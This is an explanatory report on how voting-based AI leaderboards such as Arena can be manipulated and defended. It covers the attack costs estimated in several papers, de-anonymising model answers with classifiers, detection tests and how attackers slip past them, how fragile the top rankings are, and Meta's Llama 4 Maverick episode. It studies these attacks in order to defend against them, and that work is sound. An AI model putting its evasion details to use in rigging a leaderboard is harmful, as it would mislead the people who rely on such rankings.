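### Why new and low-ranked models move more easily

A model's score behaves much like an average, so each new vote counts for less as votes accumulate. Suppose a model has n votes against opponents of about its own strength. One more win raises its win rate by about 0.5/n. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the extra win adds roughly

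347/n points.

Gaining 10 points takes about 70 additional wins for the last-placed model in Huang and colleagues' data, which has 2,443 votes, and about 2,200 for the third-placed model, which has 77,509. The formula is approximate because it holds the opponents' scores fixed, but it explains most of the difference between the top and bottom of the list. Low-ranked models move easily mainly because they have few votes. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, they needed on average 30% as many rigged votes as high-ranked models to climb a few places.

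Any new model has few votes, so a small number of rigged ones can move its score. At Arena's current minimum of 1,000 votes, about 30 extra wins raise the score by 10 points. At the 2,000 votes that Arena previously waited for before announcing models it had tested ahead of release, the same gain would have taken about 60. Sites also tend to show new models more often to settle their scores, so an attacker spends less time waiting for the model to appear. Honest votes gradually dilute the rigged ones, but a producer may care most about its model's rank in launch week, before many honest votes have come in.

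How many places a model climbs also depends on how close its rivals' scores are, since a ten-point gain may move it past several of them or none. Fleisig and colleagues compared many possible reasons why some models gained more than others from dishonest votes, and the strongest predictor was the number of models up to 50 points above the target. After they controlled for this and the other factors, the target's own rank made little difference.

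### What is known about real attacks

The researchers avoided interfering with the live ranking. Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did the same the next month. In January 2025, Huang and colleagues' paper included a note in which Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

That is some evidence, since Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, which none of the vote counts above account for. It is not very strong, because an attacker who votes honestly much of the time may be hard to tell from an ordinary visitor. The statement is also almost two years old. Since then, much more money has come to depend on the ranking, and AI agents have become much better at operating websites.

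People who bet on the rankings have a motive to move a chosen model, as do producers and their fans. Mousterou (2025) noted on 3 January that the prediction market Polymarket was taking bets on which company would have the top AI model at the end of the month, and that the Arena leaderboard would decide the bets. Gemini was the favourite at 83%. Such bets continue, including one that pays out even if the model only ties for first place by Arena score, according to the terms reproduced in Struct's *will meta have a 1 ai model this year*. The same page lists a bet on the score at which a new Claude model would enter the leaderboard, with $77,500 traded, and a bet on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026, with $1.81 million traded.

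Unlike a producer, a bettor only needs the right order on one date, can profit from pushing a model down as well as up, and need not be connected to any company on the list. This makes it harder to guess who was behind a suspicious result. A bettor's possible winnings also limit how much is worth spending on manipulation, while a producer hoping for customers may not feel such a limit.

An anonymous forum user claims to have done this by voting on Arena with a script, and to have won bets on two markets. Other people in the discussion put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena replied that a script would not be enough to get past its defences and that attackers might not notice when it filtered out their votes. This left open whether it had filtered out these votes. The forum removed the post, reportedly at Arena's request. Winning the bets would not prove that the votes had worked, because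 the model might have finished first anyway. The simulations make the claim plausible, but no public evidence confirms it.

A firmer report comes from *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), an open network for comparing robot-control programs in real-world tests. In June 2026 its maintainers reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation", partly flagged by other robotics researchers, and changed their procedures, according to *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (Pertsch, 2026). But "benchmark manipulation" could refer to dishonest comparisons or to something done by the teams that submit programs, so this is not a confirmed case of vote rigging either. There still seems to be no publicly confirmed case of dishonest votes changing a model's place on Arena itself.

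## Detecting dishonest votes and making them expensive

No arena can keep out every dishonest vote, because someone with enough money could hire people to visit the site and vote as instructed. Huang and colleagues accept this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* and judge each defence by how much it raises the cost of an attack.

### What an attack costs

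Their formula has three parts:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × account price + N × action price + detector.

N is the number of actions the attack needs, including every battle the attacker requests. Each account can take at most m actions, and the brackets round N/m up to a whole number of accounts. The detector is the classifier that recognises the target's answers.

Huang and colleagues estimate that collecting answers from 30 models to train the detector would cost up to $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the 200 prompts they used. On a site without defences, an attacker can carry out the rest of the attack with one free account, at no further cost.

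The other prices depend on the market, so suppose that an account with a verified phone number or email address costs $1, that the site allows 50 actions per account, and that a commercial service solves CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) for $2 per thousand. The simulated climb from 5th place to 1st took 206,000 interactions.

| Defences | Accounts | Actions | Detector | Total |
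|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $440 | $440 |
| Login and rate limit | $4,120 | $0 | $440 | $4,560 |
| The same, plus a CAPTCHA per action | $4,120 | $412 | $440 | $4,972 |
| The same, plus a new prompt and detector per action | $4,120 | $453,612 | – | $457,732 |

Login and rate limits work only in combination. Login without a limit would add $1 to the attacker's costs, since one account could do everything. A limit without login is also weak, because an attacker can return as a new visitor from another internet address. A limit that resets every day protects less than the table shows, because an attacker who spreads the work over 20 days needs only 206 accounts.

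An attack could still be profitable at these prices. The $10,000 to $15,000 reportedly won in the unconfirmed betting scheme is two to three times the cost of an attack with login, limits and CAPTCHAs in place. The attack would cost more today because the leaderboard has over five times as many votes and ranks more models. An attacker would need nearly 670,000 battles just to encounter the target often enough, which would cost about $15,000 at the same prices.

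A better attack also needs fewer actions. In simulations by Min and colleagues, raising a model five places took about 20,000 battles for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared, and about 5,000 for one who voted in every battle. At 50 actions per account, the first attacker would need 400 accounts and the second 100.

These defences also burden honest users. Most already have an email address or phone number, but Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. They suggest setting the rate limit at some point in the distribution of honest use, such as the median, which would inconvenience up to half of all users. A looser limit might affect few people, since the 477,322 users in their data cast 1.67 million votes, or about 3.5 each. CAPTCHAs seem less worthwhile. If each took ten seconds, voters would have spent more than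 25,000 hours on them to cast the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text list, while the attacker in the table pays $412.

### Requiring new prompts

The defence in the last row of the table looks very strong. A site can reject prompts it has seen before, or give less weight to votes on them. An attacker who needs a separate detector for every prompt then has to spend up to $2.20 per action.

But a more general classifier avoids most of that cost. Min and colleagues built one that also works on new prompts, using answers to 4,000 prompts from each of 25 models. At Huang and colleagues' prices and answer lengths, collecting those answers would cost about $100, plus a few hours on two graphics processors. Min and colleagues' attack still raised the target models' rankings when they ran it with unseen prompts. The classifier was less accurate than a detector built for one prompt, and telling apart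 427 models would be harder than telling apart 25. Even so, the $458,000 figure applies only to the more expensive method. A producer that has given its own model a hidden mark can identify that model's answers to new prompts just as easily.

Honest users lose little under this rule, apart from those who like to try the same favourite question on many models.

### Looking for unusual voters

A site can also compare each voter's record with what an ordinary voter would do. The test that Huang and colleagues propose first estimates, from past votes, the probability of every choice a voter made. It then computes

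T = −2 × Σ ln P(choice),

which is large when the record contains many unlikely choices. To judge how large is too large, the site simulates many honest voters and counts how many of them have a T at least as high. If fewer than 1% do, it flags the voter.

In the three-model example, honest voters choose C over B 30% of the time. An honest voter who meets that pair ten times would vote for C every time with a probability of only about six in a million, so an account with that record is easy to catch. But an honest voter picks C at least seven times in ten with a probability of 1.06%, so a dishonest voter who picks C seven times just escapes a 1% cutoff. That is four more votes for C than an honest voter would cast on average. Over 100 battles, the same test lets through only about 11 extra votes. An attacker can therefore shift about 40 votes unnoticed with ten accounts of ten votes each,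 but only about 11 with one account of 100 votes. Rate limits make the test less effective because they push attackers towards many accounts with short records.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the test caught attackers who voted for the target and chose at random in other battles, but missed those who used the public ranking to vote like everyone else in those battles. Min and colleagues found that the test also caught the version of their attack that refits the scores before each vote. However, when the attacker cast about 20% of its votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain in rank. The simpler version, which uses only published scores, was hard to detect even without these normal votes.

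At the 1% threshold, about 1% of honest voters fail by chance, which would be nearly 4,800 people among 477,322 users. Honest voters with unusual tastes or specialised questions would fail more often, because the test measures distance from the average voter, which can have causes other than dishonesty.

Min and colleagues also tried a cruder check for attackers who abstain whenever the target is absent. If a voter made the same choice in many battles in a row, the site discarded that voter's next 200 votes. Even with the limit set at 100 identical choices, this removed 80% of the attack's gain. Attackers can easily evade the check by varying their choices. One who voted like an ordinary user when the target was absent gained five places from 20,000 battles, as many as one who abstained. The check would also discard some of the few votes from honest visitors who read the answers but rarely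 vote.

Fleisig and colleagues propose two further checks but did not test either. The first is to flag voters whose choices keep improving the same model's rank, since honest votes should sometimes help a given model and sometimes hurt it. This needs verified logins, and it would miss a group that shares the work or a voter who manipulates only some votes. It could also flag an honest voter who simply likes one model's style. The second is to stop people from viewing many battles without voting, so that an attacker cannot skip battles until the target model appears. But people with no opinion may then vote at random, and the rule does not affect an attacker who already votes in every battle.

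### Publishing slightly wrong scores

Attackers who hide by copying the public ranking need it to be accurate, so Huang and colleagues tested publishing scores with random noise added. An attacker who copies the noisy scores votes by a slightly wrong order, while honest voters follow the true one because they judge the answers themselves. The site knows both sets of scores, so it can calculate which set better fits each voter's record.

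This caught attackers that the ordinary test had missed, and larger noise caught more of them. It also moved models further from their true ranks, which is a serious problem when the top two are 7 points apart and readers use the list to see which is better. An attacker may also be able to undo the noise by estimating the real scores from Arena's public code and released votes. If the site showed each user different noise, someone with 100 accounts could average the scores and cut the noise to about a tenth.

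### Discarding votes that contradict past results

Tests of individual voters are of limited use against someone with many accounts, so Min and colleagues tried a filter that ignores who cast a vote. It discards a vote for a model if past scores gave the opponent more than a certain chance of winning. The table shows how many places the target gained at different thresholds. The second column gives the lead on Arena's scale at which the filter starts discarding votes.

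| Threshold | Lead in points | Every battle, refitting scores | Every battle, published scores only | Target's battles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 382 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 80% | 241 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 70% | 147 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Even the strictest filter removed less than half of the gain. It has no effect on votes between models less than 147 points apart, which include every battle between close rivals at the top. In the three-model example, the fitted scores give B a 66% chance of beating C, so the filter would accept all the votes for C that put A ahead.

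Lowering the threshold to 65% would block them, but it would also discard the 30 honest votes for C and leave B with a record of 70–0. This kind of filter is hard to recommend because it removes honest upsets along with dishonest ones. That exaggerates the differences between models, and a model with an unfairly low score loses the votes that would correct it.

### Limiting the effect of slanted prompts

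None of these checks would stop people who vote sincerely but choose prompts that suit one model. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight. Thousands of extra battles in Hungarian would then make the Hungarian result more precise without giving it more weight in the overall ranking.

Weighting groups equally, however, makes votes in small groups very powerful. Fleisig and colleagues' data had about 100,000 votes in some 40 languages. If each language counted equally, a vote in a language with only 20 battles would carry 1/800 of the total weight, 125 times the 1/100,000 it would carry if every vote counted equally. An attacker would target such a language. The site could require a minimum number of votes per group or combine the small ones, but it would still have to decide which groups matter, and speakers of the common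 languages would lose influence.

Fleisig and colleagues also outline a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that needs no fixed groups. In the standard fit, the hundredth copy of a comparison pushes the scores about as hard as the first. In the modified one, the strength of an answer x is

s(x) = Σ K(x, z) × e^(score of the model that wrote z),

where the sum covers all the answers z in the data and K measures how similar two answers and their prompts are. The chance that x beats y is s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)). If someone floods the site with Hungarian battles, the target's many Hungarian answers enter the sums for its opponents' Hungarian answers as well. Raising the target's score then strengthens both sides, so each further win has less effect. The proposal is theoretical so far, and comparing millions of answers with one another could be expensive.

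### When one person can vote under many names

Voting theorists have asked whether a voting rule could make extra accounts useless, so that a site would not need to detect them. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by voting more than once. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), Vincent Conitzer worked out which false-name-proof rules also treat all options alike and never make a person worse off for having voted.

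In a vote between two options, a second copy of a ballot must not help the person who cast it, or people would vote twice. It must not hurt them either, or an honest voter who agreed with an earlier ballot would do better not to vote. The result can therefore depend only on which options have supporters, not on how many each has. If both have at least one, and the rule treats the options equally, the winner must be chosen by a fair coin toss.

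Conitzer proved that with more options, the rule can do little except pick a winner at random, or draw two options at random and elect the one that every voter prefers, tossing a coin if any voters disagree. In the three-model example, voters disagree about every pair, so each model would win with probability one third regardless of the vote counts. A leaderboard using such a rule would have to discard nearly all the information in its votes.

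The outlook improves if extra votes cost something. Liad Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), showed that for two options, the best false-name-proof rule elects the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If a win is worth v to someone and an extra vote costs c, the vote is not worth buying if it raises the chance of winning by at most c/v. In the worked example, login, limits and CAPTCHAs cost about 2 cents per action. To deter a bettor with $10,000 at stake, the rule could let each vote raise the chance of winning by at most 1 in 500,000, so a model would need a lead of at least 250,000 votes to be certain of winning. With $1 million at stake, the lead would have to be 25 million, more than all the votes on Arena's text list.

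Arena's list, by contrast, always puts the model with the higher score first, so near a tie a few votes can decide the order. Wagman and Conitzer also found that if people can share the cost of extra votes, even the best rule elects the majority's choice with a fairly low probability, however large the electorate. This is discouraging for an arena, where many fans or employees may want the same model to win.

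### Estimators built for corrupted votes

Another approach is to accept that some votes are dishonest and fit the scores to limit their effect. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit offers little protection. Extra wins equal to 1% of a model's votes raise its score by about 3.5 points, half the gap between the top two models on 22 November.

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) assumes that honest comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula. An adversary who knows all the data and the true scores then adds, deletes or changes some of the comparisons. The true scores can still be recovered because the pairs constrain one another. For example, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C. The paper's algorithm removes suspect comparisons before estimating the scores.

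In the easiest case, where all n models have met so often that luck plays no part, such methods could recover the true scores as long as the adversary has falsified fewer than n/4 of each model's pairings. If a second set of scores also fit all but fewer than n/4 of each model's pairings, it would disagree with the true scores on fewer than n/2 of any model's pairings. But two different sets of scores divide the models into groups according to how much each model's score shifts between the sets, and a model in the smallest group has at least n/2 pairings with models outside it. The two sets disagree on all of those pairings, so no second set can fit.

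Real arenas do not match these assumptions well. In the three-model example, A leads B by 14 points and B leads C by 147, so A should lead C by 161, but the recorded 60–40 split corresponds to only 70. An algorithm that looks for inconsistent pairs would flag this data even though every vote is honest. An attacker who votes in every battle also corrupts nearly every pair slightly instead of concentrating on a few, so no pair stands out. Twenty thousand votes spread over the 8,256 possible pairs of 129 models come to two or three per pair, compared with an average of about 240 per pair in the historical data.

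*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) counts dishonest voters instead of dishonest pairings. In computer science, a Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way, including conspiring with others. The method gives a reliable ranking as long as honest voters outnumber Byzantine ones, even if the Byzantine voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm. No method can guarantee a reliable ranking when half the voters are Byzantine, because if each half votes according to a different set of scores, the data look the same whichever half is honest.

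The guarantee holds even if almost half of all voters are dishonest, but a person with 1,000 accounts counts as 1,000 voters, so it depends on the same identity checks as the simpler defences. It also assumes that honest voters share one scale of quality and differ only by chance, so it does not ensure that people with minority tastes keep their influence. With about 3.5 votes per user, an arena would have trouble telling dishonest voters or people with minority tastes from ordinary voters.

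### What Arena says it uses

Arena has become less open about its defences. In May 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, said its method for identifying anomalous users was public, so that others could reproduce its analysis. By January 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, Arena had Cloudflare bot protection, detection of malicious users and rate limits, and was adding login and Google's reCAPTCHA. A superseded version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, with rules from mid-2025, listed concerns that included Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. It still described statistical methods and optional login as plans.

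Arena's 2026 policies no longer mention login, CAPTCHAs or tests of voters, either in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, or in the later text. The changelog records no change to vote security between late April and late October. Arena may still be using all these measures without describing them, since describing a test helps people evade it.

The measures Arena describes are limits on use. A help page from March lists limits for each model and for chats overall (Arena, 2026). These are meant to prevent abuse and automated use, and users cannot pay to remove them. In June the company introduced a daily limit for everyone, which it presented as part of a new credit system and did not link to vote rigging (Arena, 2026). Whatever their purpose, both sets of limits reduce the number of actions an account can take.

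Arena may also have made rigging slightly harder on 12 May, when it began counting votes from battles that started as ordinary one-model chats. It had been turning 10% of these chats into battles since March. The change adds honest votes from people who did not ask for a battle, which dilutes the dishonest ones. It also introduced biases towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with. Arena says it corrects for both when fitting the scores for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

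Arena now also releases less data. Under its previous policy, it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could reproduce it. It now promises only "a fraction of the data". This does little to stop attackers, because Min and colleagues' attack worked about as well from published scores alone, but it makes it harder for outsiders to look for suspicious patterns or check whether Arena's own filters favour anyone. Arena announced the change when it recalculated some of Claude Fable 5's scores in July using only votes from 1 July onwards. It could be similarly open about suspicious votes by publishing how many it removed for each model and how the scores would look with them included, without revealing how it found them.

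## How few votes decide the top places

No filter catches every dishonest vote, so it matters how many votes decide a top place. When two models are close, that number can be very small, even if every vote is honest.

### Removing the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, measured how few votes decide the top places by removing votes from released data and refitting the scores. They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who simulated attacks on Arena. They call a ranking top-k robust at level α if removing at most a share α of the votes can never change which models are in the top k. In the three-model example, removing votes for B over A displaces B with the fewest removals. Removing six brings the two models level, and removing seven puts A first. With 300 votes in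 all, B's first place is therefore robust at 2% but not at 2.5%.

Real datasets are too large for anyone to try every possibility. According to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), there are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. The researchers therefore estimate the influence of each vote separately. They take one model inside the top k and one outside it, fit the scores to all the votes, and calculate how fast the gap between the two models would shrink if a given vote counted for slightly less. If I(v) is that rate for vote v, the gap after removing a set of votes is roughly

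gap on all the votes − Σ I(v),

where the sum covers the removed votes. The most damaging set is then easy to find, because it consists of the votes with the largest I(v). The researchers remove those votes, refit the scores exactly and check whether the two models have changed places. They start with the closest pairs and stop at the first change. For about 50,000 votes, this took under three minutes on a personal computer.

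Because of the refit, any change the method reports is real. If it finds none, the ranking may still be fragile, since influential votes can mask one another. When they do, removing all of them has a large effect even though removing any one has little.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
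| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the ranks of two preview versions of GPT-4. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects. Both preferred a much weaker model's answer to that of a leading GPT-4 version. The researchers also used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and its verdicts differed from both votes. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong answer, not paid attention, or not known which was better. The votes come from an early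 release of the dataset with less than 1% as many votes as today's text list, so the two-vote figure does not apply to the current leader.

Removing votes at random has far less effect. The researchers removed a random 1% of each dataset 100 times. The leader changed only on Chatbot Arena with human votes, in 23 of the trials, even though about 575 votes were removed each time.

### Why some arenas were harder to change

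Close competition explains much of the difference. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that changing the leader on Chatbot Arena took two removals with every model included, 38 after they deleted all battles involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they deleted the models in second to fifth place.

MT-bench has 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. The researchers think both features make its rankings more robust. Arena visitors, by contrast, often ask for things like poems or film recommendations, where tastes differ. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also more robust than any of the arenas when AI judges replaced the humans. MT-bench also covers only six models, so there may be fewer close rivals.

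These percentages tend to fall as a dataset grows. If two models meet n times, a lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds about 1.96√n votes, and removing k + 1 of the leader's votes reverses a lead of k. With 100 votes, the smallest significant lead is 20 votes, or 20% of the data. With a million, it is about 1,960 votes, or 0.2%. So even when removing a small percentage of a large dataset would reverse a lead, luck alone may rarely produce a lead of that size. The number of votes matters more to an attacker than the percentage.

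### Reversing and adding votes

Only the organiser can delete votes, so an outsider would need another way to attack a ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the same calculation to reversing votes and adding new ones. Reversing a vote amounts to removing it and adding its opposite. In the three-model example, A takes first place after four reversals of B-over-A votes, compared with seven removals or seven additions.

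The table shows how many changes it took to replace the leader, up to a limit of 5% of each dataset. For added votes, it uses the version in which the attacker chooses which model wins.

| Data | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
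| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 46 | None found |

Some of the removal counts are higher than those of Huang, Shen and colleagues, who removed only 2 votes on Chatbot Arena and 18 on WebDev Arena. Neither method is certain to find the smallest set of votes, and the teams may have treated ties differently, so all these numbers are best read as upper limits.

The last column probably makes three of the rankings look safer than they are. The method seems to add each possible result at most once, and MT-bench, with six models, has only 30 possible results. On a live site, people can cast the same vote repeatedly.

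The rest of the list moves much less than the top place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 if they are identical. After 30 well-chosen reversals on Chatbot Arena, τ was still about 0.985, meaning about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models had changed order. Deleting the most influential model, along with 6.2% of the votes, had a larger effect, moving 28 models by up to 10 places.

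The same calculation can guide an attack. In simulated streams of battles, an attack guided this way needed about 74 votes on average to move a model across a chosen boundary, compared with 92 for the all-battle method of Min and colleagues.

### Why the top score is too high

Luck also inflates the winner's score, because a model is more likely to finish first when it has been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two models that solve 50% and 50.5% of tasks in the long run. On a test of 500 tasks, the weaker model wins 43% of the time. The winner, whichever model it is, scores 51.5% on average, but its true success rate averages 50.3%.

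Their method, RULER, estimates the inflation from the test results themselves. It draws a random sample of m of the N tasks, with repeats allowed, and ranks the models on that sample. It then compares the score of the model in place k with the same model's score on all the tasks. After thousands of samples,

correction for place k = √(m/N) × average of (score in the sample − score on all N tasks).

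The organiser subtracts this from the score of the model in place k. The square root is needed because a smaller sample is noisier than the full test. With 500 tasks, m is 268. Using fewer than N tasks matters when models are nearly equal, because the gap between their scores is then mostly luck. With a full-size sample, the organiser would treat too much of that gap as real, while a smaller sample has enough noise to outweigh it.

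Xu and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries, two were tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

The samples also show how stable each model's place is. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed model did in 26%. RULER gives every model a range of places covering the middle 80% of its results, then forms tiers from the top down. A model joins the current tier if its range and those of all the tier's members have at least one place in common. Otherwise, it starts a new tier. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 models, whose ranges all include sixth place.

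The theorem behind the correction assumes that the set of models is fixed, that tasks are drawn independently from one population, and that the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. If several models share the top group, the winner's inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues prove that the average error left after the correction shrinks faster than this, provided that m grows without limit while m/N approaches zero. Under nearly the same conditions, the probability that the tiers match the true groups approaches 1.

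These guarantees apply to very large tests. Real models are rarely exactly equal, and 268 is more than half of 500. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart, the true inflation was below 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18. On average, though, the method seems to help. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks of 14 benchmarks and checked their scores on the other half, the correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.4 points to 0.7.

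RULER needs every model's result on every task, so it does not apply directly to a preference arena, where each vote compares only two models. It also uses only the listed entries, so it cannot correct for versions that a producer tested and left out.

### What ties and tiers do to the incentives

If a leaderboard published only tiers, a producer would gain nothing from the easiest kind of manipulation, such as moving a model from third to first within the top tier. But the producer of a model just below that tier would have more to gain than before, because one more step would make the model a joint leader.

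Changing a ranking usually takes more votes when the ranking accounts for confidence intervals. Huang, Shen and colleagues repeated their test under Arena's older ranking rule, which allowed several models to share first place if their confidence intervals overlapped. Changing the membership of the top group required removing 29 votes on Chatbot Arena instead of 2, and 160 on WebDev Arena instead of 18. But on Search Arena it required removing only 25 instead of 61, because a model just outside the group needed only a small change to join it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the lower-ranked model's interval to end up entirely above its rival's, which took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply overtaking the rival.

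The size of the top tier depends on how wide the organiser makes each model's range. On SWE-bench Verified, widening the range from 80% to 99% of a model's results expands the top tier from 13 models to 29. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show that the ranges also depend on what the organiser treats as chance. They compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. The models were clearly distinguishable when the analysis treated every answer as separate evidence. When it treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. An organiser with paying customers should make these choices before seeing the results.

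Treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap can also reward a model for having few votes. Suppose the leader's interval is ±5 points, and a model 25 points behind has 1,000 votes and an interval of about ±22 points. The intervals overlap, so the two models count as tied. With 10,000 votes, the second model's interval would shrink to about ±7 points and the tie would disappear. A producer might therefore prefer to replace its model before many votes come in.

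Checking whether two models' intervals overlap also produces more ties than necessary. If two scores each have a margin of 5 points and independent errors, the margin on their difference is only about 7 points, but the intervals overlap until the scores are 10 points apart. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead builds ranges of ranks from intervals for the differences between scores.

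As data accumulate, the intervals shrink and tiers break up, so tiny leads become valuable again. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an indifference margin to prevent this. Two models would count as different only if the evidence showed the gap between them was larger than an amount that matters in practice, such as two percentage points.

On 14 November 2025, LMArena announced a new ranking method that gives every model its own rank instead of letting models share places. Ties now appear only in the rank spreads, and LMArena considers two models tied if their spreads overlap. These ties do not sort models into tiers, since A can be tied with B, and B with C, while A is clearly ahead of C.

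### Telling a fragile ranking from a manipulated one

A ranking that a few votes can change has not necessarily been manipulated. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team, most likely because the best teams are closely matched. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that organisers respond to such fragility by collecting more data, reporting results more cautiously or delaying an update, rather than treating it as evidence that the data are invalid.

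A manipulated ranking can also look stable. Suppose someone adds 100 votes for A over B to the three-model example. A moves into first place, and restoring B to the top now requires removing 95 of the 400 votes. Before the attack, removing only 7 of the 300 votes was enough to change the leader, so the rigged ranking would appear far more robust on the data-dropping test than the original.

The test is useful to an investigator mainly because it produces a short list of votes to examine. Those votes are suspicious if they came from a handful of accounts or arrived within the same hour, but votes from unrelated visitors may reflect mistakes or unusual tastes.

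Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, developed a formal test of whether a small set of data points has more influence than chance would explain. They split the remaining data into blocks, find the most influential set in each, and use those sets' influence to estimate how large the maximum influence would normally be. Their test covers linear regression but not the Bradley-Terry fit. An arena could try something similar by simulating many sets of honest votes from its fitted scores and counting how often removing so few votes changes the leader. An unusual result would show that the votes did not fit the model, but fraud might not be the cause.

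## Submitting many versions and publishing the best

A producer can inflate its model's score by testing several versions in private and publishing only the one that scores highest, because the highest score tends to owe something to luck. This works even if every vote is honest. Researchers have documented this kind of testing on Arena, whose rules allow it.

### Private testing before Llama 4

The rules that LMSYS published in 2024 let producers test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. Each test ran until the model's score settled or the producer withdrew the model. The site then removed the model and sent the score only to the producer, with a sample of up to 20% of the votes. About two years after its launch, the site had run more than 300 of these tests and evaluated more than 400 public models, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

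*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that producers used this option unevenly. The researchers sampled battles from January to March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to their producers. On the main arena, they counted 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta had 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none.

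Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice is older. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th, and another Google model on the 21st. They think a company is unlikely to produce two leading models in a week unless it has been testing several at once. This evidence is indirect, since a company might have planned two releases close together.

Singh and colleagues concluded that Arena had an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena rejected this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the testing rules had been public since March 2024 and said that any producer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. Since January 2025, it had also helped Cohere, through which Singh and colleagues submitted their own test models, to evaluate nine unreleased models. This was two to three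 times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested.

Each side is partly right, because the 2024 rules openly describe private testing and withdrawal but don't say that a producer may test many versions of a model at once. A small lab could have read them and assumed it was allowed to test only one. LMArena promised to state the permission explicitly, and its mid-2025 policy did so.

### The Maverick episode

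Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. The larger, Maverick, quickly took second place on Arena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But voters had judged "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had optimised for chat, rather than the standard version that people could download. The standard version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

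In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what LMArena expected from producers. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the site.

Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which Willison also reproduces, attributed the Arena score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that readers were not told the score did not apply to the freely available model. Meta said it experimented with many versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama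 4 on benchmarks.

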